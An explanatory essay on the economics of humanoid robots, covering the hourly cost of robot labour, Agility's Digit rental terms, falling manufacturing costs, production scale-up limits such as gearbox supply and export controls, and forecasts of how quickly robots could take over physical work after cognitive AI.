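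Wheels might have been enough for the first BMW trial. Figure estimates that its robots walked over 200 miles (about 320 kilometres) while helping to make 30,000 cars, which is about 11 metres and 40 steps per car. A wheeled robot could easily cover that distance on a factory floor. Legs would matter more if the robot had to step over something, climb stairs or turn in a space too tight for a stable wheeled base.

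Several humanoid makers already offer wheeled models. Galbot's S1, introduced in January 2026, has two arms on a wheeled base and is built for heavy loads in factories and warehouses. AgiBot's G2 also has wheels. Rodney Brooks has predicted that successful "humanoids" will eventually have wheels, varying numbers of arms, and sensors where people have none, and that companies will still call them humanoids. If he is right, growing humanoid sales won't settle the argument about legs, because many of the robots sold may not have them.

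The case for legs is stronger in homes, which have stairs and narrow gaps between furniture. Yet ACT-2 and π0.5 controlled wheeled robots in their household work, and a two-legged robot that falls could hurt a child or a pet. For many flats and single-storey houses, a wheeled robot with good hands may be the better choice. A factory could help resolve the dispute by running legged and wheeled robots with the same hands and the same policy for several months, and counting finished trolleys, falls and interventions.

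## What an hour of robot work costs

Published estimates of a humanoid's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, attributes much of this range to differences in what the estimates include. The $2 figure is a forecast from the consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), and covers energy, software and maintenance but not the purchase of the robot. Some higher estimates describe early deployments in which robots worked few hours and people supervised them closely. An employer instead needs to know the cost of having a robot do as much work as a person does in an hour.

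### Pricing one human hour of output

That cost, *C*, is

*C* = (*P*/(*LH*) + *mP*/*H* + *e* + *w*/*k*)/*s* + *qw*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Price of the robot | $50,000 |
| *L* | Service life in years | 3 |
| *H* | Working hours a year | 4,000 |
| *m* | Yearly maintenance as a share of the price | 0.1 |
| *e* | Energy per hour | $0.10 |
| *w* | Human wage per hour, with benefits | $30 |
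| *k* | Robots per supervisor | 10 |
| *s* | Speed relative to a person | 1/3 |
| *q* | Hours people spend fixing problems, per hour of output | 0.1 |

The part in brackets is the cost of running the robot for an hour:

4.17 + 1.25 + 0.10 + 3.00 = $8.52

A robot working at a third of a person's speed needs three hours to do one hour of human work, which costs $25.55. Six minutes of human repair time adds $3, for a total of about $29, just under the hourly wage. The next table shows how the total changes when one input is varied at a time.

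| Change | Cost of one human hour of output |
|---|---|
| None | $29 |
| Price halved | $20 |
| Robot free | $12 |
| Speed doubled to two-thirds of a person's | $16 |
| Speed equal to a person's | $12 |
| 50 robots per supervisor | $21 |
| One robot per supervisor | $110 |
| 2,000 working hours a year | $45 |
| Service life of one year | $54 |
| Maintenance doubled | $32 |
| Energy cost doubled | $29 |
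| Repair time doubled | $32 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves more than halving its price, because a faster robot also needs less supervision and maintenance for each job. Supervision matters most when one person can look after only a few robots. Going from ten robots per supervisor to 50 saves about $7 per human hour of output, but going from ten to one adds $81. If each robot needed its own supervisor, a human hour of output would cost $93 even if the robot were free. With the other inputs unchanged, each supervisor has to cover at least nine robots for the cost to stay below the wage.

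The smaller costs are fairly well known. Electricity for Figure 03 would cost about nine cents an hour, based on the 460 watts estimated earlier and a price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots and similar machines, cites yearly maintenance of 10–20% of the purchase price for ordinary service robots, and more for humanoids that need a specialist technician.

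### Renting a Digit

Agility Robotics had to disclose Digit's prices and costs before listing its shares in November 2026. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the terms for the next model. Renting one costs about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Buying one costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

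Over Agility's assumed five-year life, renting costs $107,000 a year and buying costs $80,000. The cost per hour then depends on the schedule:

| Hours worked a week | Bought | Rented | Rented, at half a person's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $38 | $51 | $103 |
| 80 | $19 | $26 | $51 |
| 120 | $13 | $17 | $34 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, including benefits. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that a rented Digit is cheaper only if it works more than about 68 hours a week. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the filing, uses a lower labour cost of $24–28 an hour, based on the median US wage for people who move goods by hand. That raises the threshold to around 330 hours a month, or 76 a week. Many warehouses run two shifts at busy times and only one in quiet months such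 as February, but the robot's rent is the same all year.

These comparisons assume that Digit works as fast as a person, but Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to do the work of one person. If that holds for Digit, renting robots costs more than employing a person for the same work, even if each robot runs 120 hours a week, and that is before adding the cost of supervision.

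Agility also says that a buyer would recover the initial investment in about 1.1 years. 具身志 (2026), in *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？*, explains that this figure is the $200,000 price divided by the value of the labour replaced in a year, about $190,000 at 120 hours a week. The calculation leaves out the deployment fee and the yearly charges. Including them gives 1.4 years, and halving the robot's speed as well gives 3.7 years, which is most of its assumed life.

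The robots' working life is uncertain too. Sankar notes that Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, when most of that equipment was robots working for customers. Agility doesn't say what it wrote off, but Sankar suspects that older robots were retired before they were five years old.

The rental price has had only a limited test. Agility has one order for 1,000 of the new robots, worth about $300 million over three years if the robots meet agreed milestones. The customer also gets rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service, so the real price is lower than the rent.

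### Getting up to speed

The value of *s* can change a lot at a single site. 具身志 describes six robots from the Chinese company Robotera that sort parcels at night in a China Post centre in Shenzhen. A robot handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests in Beijing, but initially only about 100 in Shenzhen, because the lighting was dim and reflective, many parcels were soft or oddly shaped, and the robots kept disconnecting or stopping.

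Engineers worked beside the robots at night and retrained the models by day. After about six months, the robots handled 1,200 parcels an hour, as many as a skilled worker and more than the average worker's just over 1,000. In the worked example, going from a tenth of a person's speed to full speed would cut the cost from $88 to $12. But Robotera hasn't published its prices, the cost of its engineers or how often people still step in.

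Long hours don't always make up for low speed. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of tasks that depend on physical contact, estimates that one arm working 24 hours produces about 75% of what a person produces in eight. This implies that the arm works at about a quarter of a person's speed. It draws only 200 watts, so running it all night costs little, but someone has to be available when it gets stuck.

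Evidence on supervision is weaker. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) argues that teleoperation ties up one person per robot, whereas a supervisor who handles only unusual situations could cover 50 or more robots. Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, which develops this kind of supervision for parcel-handling robots. The newsletter General Robots is more optimistic and assumes that 20 robots take up a tenth of one person's time. It puts the total cost of a robot at $26,000 a year, which would be $6.50 an hour over 4,000 hours. If the robot worked at a third of human speed, matching an hour of human output would cost $19.50. Neither source reports measurements from a working fleet.

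*s* should count only successful work. If a robot moves at half a person's pace and one job in five fails, *s* is 0.4. Gao and colleagues recommend measuring the cost per success, including failed attempts, resets, human help and a share of training costs. 具身志 found no company that had published its costs, working hours, human interventions and savings all for the same project.

### What a humanoid costs to make

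Agility expects the parts for each new Digit to cost about $150,000 at launch. The robot rents for about $100,000 a year for three years, and Sankar calculates that the rent, after servicing, would cover the parts in about 21 months. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, gives $125,000 for the previous model and sees a mismatch between that figure and the annual rent. Agility has to find the money to build the robots before the rent comes in.

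Agility's targets are $75,000 in parts per robot once it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. These are company forecasts. One way to check them is with a learning curve, on which the cost falls by the same fraction *r* every time production doubles. After *n* doublings, an initial cost *c*₀ becomes

*c*ₙ = *c*₀(1 − *r*)ⁿ

Ten times as many robots is about 3.3 doublings, so the second target implies that costs fall 24% per doubling. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025), an independent estimate, starts at about $100,000 per humanoid and assumes costs fall 20% per doubling, the rate for solar panels. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take Digit's parts from $75,000 to $36,000. Todd says estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, which would bring the parts to between $63,000 and $14,000. Agility's target is therefore ambitious but within the range of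 past experience. The comparison is rough, because learning curves usually count all units ever made rather than yearly output.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats Todd's calculation for a 100,000-fold increase, which would bring production to a billion robots a year. That increase takes 16.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the total reduction is about 97.5%, which would take a $100,000 robot to $2,500. No humanoid maker has come close to that many doublings, and the cost of materials would probably slow the fall well before production reached a billion a year.

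Some humanoids are already much cheaper than Digit. According to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), Unitree took in 868 million yuan in revenue from humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500. That is an average of at most 158,000 yuan (about $23,000) each. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 60% across its main businesses. If humanoids had that margin, each cost roughly $9,000 to make.

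The $23,000 average includes many small research robots, so it doesn't show that a factory can get a useful worker for that price. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* gives a launch price of 85,000 yuan (about $12,600) for the G1, roughly a fifth of MIT's quote for a version with hands. American buyers may soon be unable to buy these robots, since Black reports that the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list.

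The investment bank William Blair forecasts that the price of a humanoid will fall from $100,000 to $20,000–30,000 at scale, and that operating costs could drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Joints and their motors account for over half of the build cost, so cheaper joints would reduce it most. Roland Berger forecasts the same price range, with training costs included. In the worked example, however, even a $25,000 robot would cost $20 for the work a person does in an hour. To get below $10, it would also have to work at about 83% of a person's speed.

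### Integration, barriers and downtime

The formula leaves out the cost of fitting a robot into a workplace. In *Models Matter*, an arm with its gripper and controller cost $30,000, and mountings, safety documentation, tooling, cables and an allowance for unexpected costs brought the total to $60,000.

Engineers' time can matter as much as equipment. Suppose two engineers each spend 1,000 hours on a new site at $60 an hour, or $120,000 in total. Spread over six robots that each work 4,000 hours a year for three years, this adds $1.67 to every robot-hour. With only one robot, it adds $10. If that robot works at a third of a person's speed, this comes to $30 for the work a person does in an hour. A small firm with one robot has much more to gain from a model that works in a new place without extra training.

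Safety barriers add equipment and take up floor space. They also reduce a robot's working hours, because it can't share an aisle with people or move freely between jobs. Agility plans to have Digits work beside people (O'Brien, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, 2026) and unveiled a model for this in September (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When the robot meets a hazard it can't interpret, it should put down its load and squat. If it stops often, the customer will save money on barriers but lose working time.

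Downtime lowers *H*, but a stopped robot on a production line can cost far more than its own lost hours because the people and machines further along wait too. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists sustained uptime as one of four conditions for large-scale use, along with working without fences, better dexterity and much lower costs.

A humanoid also has to compete with other machines. Edwards says humanoids sort around 1,000 parcels an hour in the best demonstrations, while specialised sorting robots manage between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. A warehouse busy enough to run a humanoid around the clock may save more by buying a specialised robot instead.

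### Why households count differently

People usually do their own chores unpaid, so a household is more likely to judge a robot by how much free time it provides. If NEO saved its owner half an hour of chores a day, its $499 monthly rent would come to about $33 for each hour saved. At two hours a day, it would be about $8.

Speed matters less in a home than in a factory, because a robot that takes three hours to tidy the kitchen can do it while everyone is out. The owner supervises the robot without pay, but rescuing it when it gets stuck uses up the time it was supposed to save.

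Households can also pay by the visit. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that sends a humanoid to clean flats. At $150 a visit, NEO's monthly rent would buy about three visits. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) reports a waiting list for a service at €26 an hour.

A robot service can charge a low price without being cheap to run. A $30-an-hour robot cleaning service in San Francisco relied on teleoperation, according to *Gianna Capezio Rents $30 Humanoid Robot for Cleaning Service* (Reed, 2026). If each robot needs its own operator, that price leaves little money for the robot unless the operator earns well below $30 an hour.

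## How soon physical work could follow cognitive work

When an AI model learns a new kind of office work, millions of people can use it through computers they already own. Physical work also needs a machine in each place where the work happens. This adds a delay with four parts:

1. Learning the skills: developers have to train policies that are good enough for paid work.
2. Building the robots: factories have to produce them, along with their gears, motors and batteries.
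3. Installing them: someone has to fit each robot into a workplace or home.
4. Gaining permission and trust: regulators, employers and the public have to accept them.

A company can build a robot factory while its robots are still learning. Tesla is doing this with Optimus, at the risk of producing robots that have no work to do.

### Faster research, slow tests

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that learning physical skills might add almost no delay. He assumes an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person. Some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. People have also used remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later for surgery, so machines can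 do skilled physical work when controlled competently.

The argument depends on what counts as a remote job. Teleoperating a robot is one, so an AI that could do every remote job could by definition control robots, but one that could do only office work might still be clumsy at it. GPT-6 Astra could put a block in a bowl without a robot company's training data, but it was far too slow to catch a slipping glass.

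AI can also speed up robotics before it controls robots well. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, which might significantly accelerate progress. This is probably the best reason to expect physical work to follow cognitive work sooner than past experience suggests, because it uses cheap cognitive work to produce the data that robots lack.

Testing is harder to speed up. Suppose a customer will accept one failure in 10,000 jobs. If a robot completes *n* jobs without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so the developer needs roughly 30,000 successes in a row. At two minutes per job, that takes one robot 1,000 hours. A hundred robots could finish in ten hours, but adding robots wouldn't shorten the time needed to show that a finger tendon lasts three years.

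In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, disagree about how much a robot's body matters. Cotra thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies. Lee puts more weight on hands, energy use and repair. He points out that a robot wouldn't be economically viable if it had to return to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. Tesla's trouble with robot hands supports Lee's view, though robots with simple grippers have done more than many roboticists expected.

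### Eleven years from project to driverless taxi

Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. It gave a passenger a driverless ride on public roads in 2015 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but most taxis still have drivers.

Lee says that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That requires 100 times fewer failures, which would take 6.6 years if the failure rate halved every year and 3.3 years if it halved every six months. A demonstration at 99% doesn't show how fast the failure rate will fall.

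Even a working product can spread slowly. Six years before the discussion, Lee visited a university where Starship's delivery robots were carrying lunches along the pavements. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability problems, repair work and thin profit margins held them back, rather than the lack of a breakthrough.

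Robots could enter some jobs faster than driverless cars entered cities. A driverless car has to handle rare events from its first day because one mistake can kill someone. A laundry, however, can use a robot that ruins a few folds a day, and a factory can put a fence around its robot. But a home robot has to do many tasks, whereas a car only has to drive. Near a child or a hot stove, the robot also needs the same kind of protection against rare failures as a car.

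Experts disagree about how much technical work remains. In the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), experts on physical AI say that the hardest breakthroughs have been made but that robots need further advances to work in homes. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) is more cautious and says the speed of progress will depend partly on high-quality training data. Rodney Brooks's doubts about touch and Ken Goldberg's doubts about data also suggest a longer wait.

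### From 60,000 robots a year to 100 million

Makers now ship about 16,000 humanoids a quarter, or a little over 60,000 a year. Suppose they had to reach 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's output of cars. If each robot lasted three years, that would maintain a fleet of 300 million. The time needed is

*t* = ln(100,000,000 ÷ 60,000) ÷ ln *g*

where *g* is the number by which output multiplies each year. The increase is about 1,667-fold, or 10.7 doublings. It would take almost 11 years if output doubled every year and just under seven if it tripled.

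*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects growth rates from wartime production. The table compares two of them with the growth of three peacetime products. Ford's Model T output rose from about 11,000 in 1909 to 500,000 in 1916. Apple's iPhone sales rose from 12 million in 2008 to 125 million in 2012, and world electric car sales rose from 120,000 in 2012 to 17 million in 2024.

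| Product | Growth per year | Years for a 1,667-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.5 times | 5 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 7 |
| iPhone, 2008–2012 | 1.8 times | 13 |
| Ford Model T, 1909–1916 | 1.7 times | 14 |
| Electric cars, 2012–2024 | 1.5 times | 18 |

None of these products sustained the rate shown for long enough to grow 1,667-fold. The wartime rates depended on governments converting car factories to make weapons, and production fell sharply once demand ended. Doubling every year for 11 years would therefore be exceptional for a complicated machine, although humanoids start from a much lower level than the iPhone did.

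Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, and shipments in 2026 have roughly kept up that pace. This is almost as fast as American tank production grew in the Second World War. If the growth continued at that rate, output would pass 100 million a year in a little over five years. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

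They also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. If output then doubled every year from 3–10 million, it would reach 100 million a year between about 2034 and 2036.

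The time it takes to build factories is one reason for the slow start. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, so making 100 million would require about 200.

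Todd is more optimistic about converting car plants. Carmakers produce about 135 billion kg of cars a year. If half of that capacity went to 80 kg robots, it would produce about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might be possible in under five years. But this assumes that a kilogram of robot is no harder to make than a kilogram of car. One reader objected that robots need careful calibration and many small joints with fine tolerances, and that a large factory depends on several layers of suppliers.

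### Gears run short before batteries

A reducer is the precise gearbox between a motor and a joint. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 in a typical humanoid. They calculated how many humanoids the world could build if every part of each kind went into them:

| Part | Humanoids a year from current output | Increase needed for 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 200 times |
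| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 100 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 80 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 67 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 22 times |

The real limits are lower because other machines use the same parts. Batteries are a much smaller problem. If each had a 2.3 kWh battery like Figure 03's, 100 million humanoids would use about 12% of the 2 billion kWh of batteries the world makes in a year.

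Production of reducers is easier to scale up than production of computer chips, since reducers' tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could make four times as many by 2030 on current plans, or 10 to 30 times as many after a surge in demand. A humanoid with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, which could use up some of that growth, and the ones in its fingers have to be much smaller.

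Some suppliers are already expanding quickly. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that EYOU Robot sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expects to ship over a million in 2026. At 20 to 40 joints per robot, a million is enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) forecasts much slower growth in China's whole market for harmonic (strain wave) reducers, from 3.8 billion yuan to 4.8 billion, or 26%. Because that forecast is in yuan, falling prices may hide some of the growth in units. Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, reports that competition is making hands cheaper but that high-precision parts remain difficult.

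China has a large advantage in supplying these parts. The founder of the robot maker EngineAI told Tao and Zhang that the company can buy about 80% of its core components within 10 km of its base in Shenzhen. China also dominates the supply of dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths used in motor magnets. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026) says that a humanoid uses about 30 motors and that China has paused some of its export controls only until January 2027. The article promotes a company that hopes to supply rare earths from outside China, which is an incentive to stress the danger.

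The United States and China are both restricting trade in robots. *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that China threatened to retaliate after the United States banned imports of Chinese robots, with rare earths as one source of leverage. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need licences for large legged robots, integrated joints and some robot software. *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) notes that small consumer humanoids fall below the weight limit and that the rules on parts and software could matter more.

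A licence requirement still allows trade, but slow approvals could hold up an American production line. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) reports that American makers are turning to Taiwanese suppliers. Replacing Chinese parts will probably raise costs at first, but world production could still keep growing quickly, with more of the robots staying in China.

### Installing and accepting them

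In the previous section's example, installing each robot took about 333 hours of engineers' time. At that rate, installing 100 million robots a year would take 33 billion hours, the full-time work of about 17 million engineers. If each robot took two hours, 100,000 people could do it. A policy that works in new places without extra data would therefore remove much of the installation delay as well as the training delay.

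Replacing even one group of workers would take a lot of robots. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at a third of a person's speed does about two-thirds of a full-time job. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Yann Rivière, who also co-wrote the production study, notes how many robots it would take to replace 7 million jobs. On these assumptions, it would take about 10.5 million, or 175 years of production at the current rate.

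Economists who expect slow adoption often point to history. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI experts, forecasters and the public, economists cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Binder replies that AI workers will spread more like newly hired skilled people than like a new kind of machine. That could be true of a robot that takes over a person's workstation. But Binder also expects companies to redesign production around machines, and having to redesign factories made electrification slow.

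Permission to operate robots becomes harder to keep as their number grows. If robots caused one serious injury per million working hours, 60,000 of them running 4,000 hours a year would cause 240 serious injuries annually, and 100 million would cause 400,000. Governments also worry about who controls the robots. The United States has moved to curb Chinese humanoids over national security and data privacy (Li, 2026, *US moves to curb Chinese humanoid robots*).

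Binder thinks regulation will slow robots but not stop them, because a state that bans them will lose business to its neighbours. This argument is convincing for goods that companies can make anywhere, but weaker for cleaning a house, repairing a roof or caring for a patient, because that work has to happen where the customer is. Todd thinks a public backlash could also keep robots out of many uses.

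### If only the cognitive half becomes free

Suppose a new kitchen costs $10,000. Half pays for design, sales and paperwork, and half for making and fitting it. If every kitchen needs the same amount of each, its cost is

*C* = *a* + *b*

where *a* is the cost of the cognitive work and *b* the cost of the physical work. If AI makes the cognitive work free, *C* falls from $10,000 to $5,000. However good the AI becomes, it can't reduce the cost further without changing the physical work.

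The price would probably fall by less than half. Cheaper kitchens attract more customers, but the number of fitters stays the same, so fitters can charge more. If the physical work becomes 20% more expensive, the kitchen costs $6,000. This resembles what economists call Baumol's cost disease, in which work that is hard to automate becomes relatively expensive as productivity rises elsewhere.

Output faces a similar limit. If people still have to do a share *h* of the work, and everyone else can move into it, output can grow by a factor of at most

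1 ÷ *h*

When *h* is one half, output can double. Binder applies the same reasoning to a world in which people do only one task in 20 and production grows 20-fold before it runs short of workers. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The calculation assumes that people can change jobs easily, but a kitchen designer would need time to become a good fitter.

The assumption of fixed proportions is also too strict. Better plans could save fitters time, and AI could guide inexperienced people through the work. Lee thinks people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. This would reduce the shortage of skilled workers, but people would still have to do the physical work.

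The same shortage makes robots more attractive. Before AI, a robot that halved the cost of physical work would save $2,500 on a $10,000 kitchen, or 25%. After AI and the rise in fitters' charges, it would save $3,000 on a $6,000 kitchen, or 50%, and there would be more kitchens to fit. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At a third of a person's speed, it would take about 18 weeks, not counting the cost of maintenance and supervision, which is still a very good investment.

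### Robots that build robots

Eventually, robots could build the factories that make more robots. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce the whole industrial system without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss an argument that output could eventually double every week, and how natural resources might limit growth.

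Binder makes a narrower calculation that assumes no new technology. It uses US government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and how much machinery and how many buildings each had. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If robots did the work, the economy's output could go into more robots, factories and power plants. Binder finds that the economy could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If only half its output were reinvested, it would double every 20 months.

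Binder estimates that if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The tables are good evidence that industry uses few enough machines per unit of output to copy itself quickly. They can't show that robots could do every job in the 402 industries, which the result assumes. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected much slower growth. Their median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, which doubles the economy in 20 years, even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They forecast GDP rather than physical output, but that can't explain most of the difference.

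Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the fastest forecast. In a comment on Todd's essay, he guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. That would take 14 doublings from today's output, or one every 26 days. A Chinese factory takes at least six months to build, so a superintelligence would have to find a much faster way of making robots.

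### Forecasts that cover physical work

Many AI forecasts leave out physical work. For example, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave dates for AI that outperforms professionals in mainly non-physical occupations, so their answers can't be used to estimate when robots will be able to do physical jobs.

Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoid shipments in 2030, and China Money Network reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts about 6.5 million a year by 2035. The table adds forecasts of what robots will be able to do and how quickly companies could build them.

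| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Todd | Perhaps 1 billion robots a year in under 5 years | Robots can replace workers, and car plants convert |
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | 1 billion humanoids a year in about a year | Superintelligence exists |
| September 2025 | Brooks | More than 10 years until humanoids with even minimal dexterity are profitable | – |
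| March 2026 | Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey | 14% chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | – |
| March 2026 | Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in 2030 | – |
| April 2026 | Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 | Demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| Reported October 2026 | Goldman Sachs | About 6.5 million humanoids sold a year by 2035 | – |

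Bank of America also forecast 90,000 shipments in 2026. Makers shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months, so they would need to ship 52,000 in the last three, more than three times what they shipped in the third quarter. Goldman's forecast requires output to multiply by about 1.7 each year, roughly as fast as Model T output grew. If that growth continued, production would reach 100 million a year around 2040.

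The economists' 14% is the chance they gave to a "rapid" scenario in which robots can help in any home or factory, and AI also writes prize-winning books and outperforms every freelance programmer. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 12.6%. Economists gave 47.4% to a "moderate" scenario in which robots do the dishes as quickly as people. An ability counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, so Figure's dishwasher demonstration wouldn't qualify.

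Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are more optimistic about a weaker milestone. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*, they give a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000. This seems reasonable, since Unitree's G1 already costs less than that and Skild's S1 already learns from video. Such a robot could still fail too often to do paid work.

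Cotra and Lee forecast a much harder milestone, AI that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Such an AI would need robots to run mines, power plants and chip factories. Cotra thinks this milestone is more likely than not within ten years, though she includes routes that don't depend on humanoids, such as tiny self-replicating machines. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Most physical jobs could disappear well before either date, because an economy can automate nearly all of its work while still needing people for repairs and awkward tasks.

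They largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years: the number of humanoids that companies make, what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with mediocre hands, would suggest he is wrong. Shipments have grown several-fold in a year, but most of the robots went to performances, research and data collection. A similar rise in repeat orders from factories and warehouses would be much stronger evidence against him.
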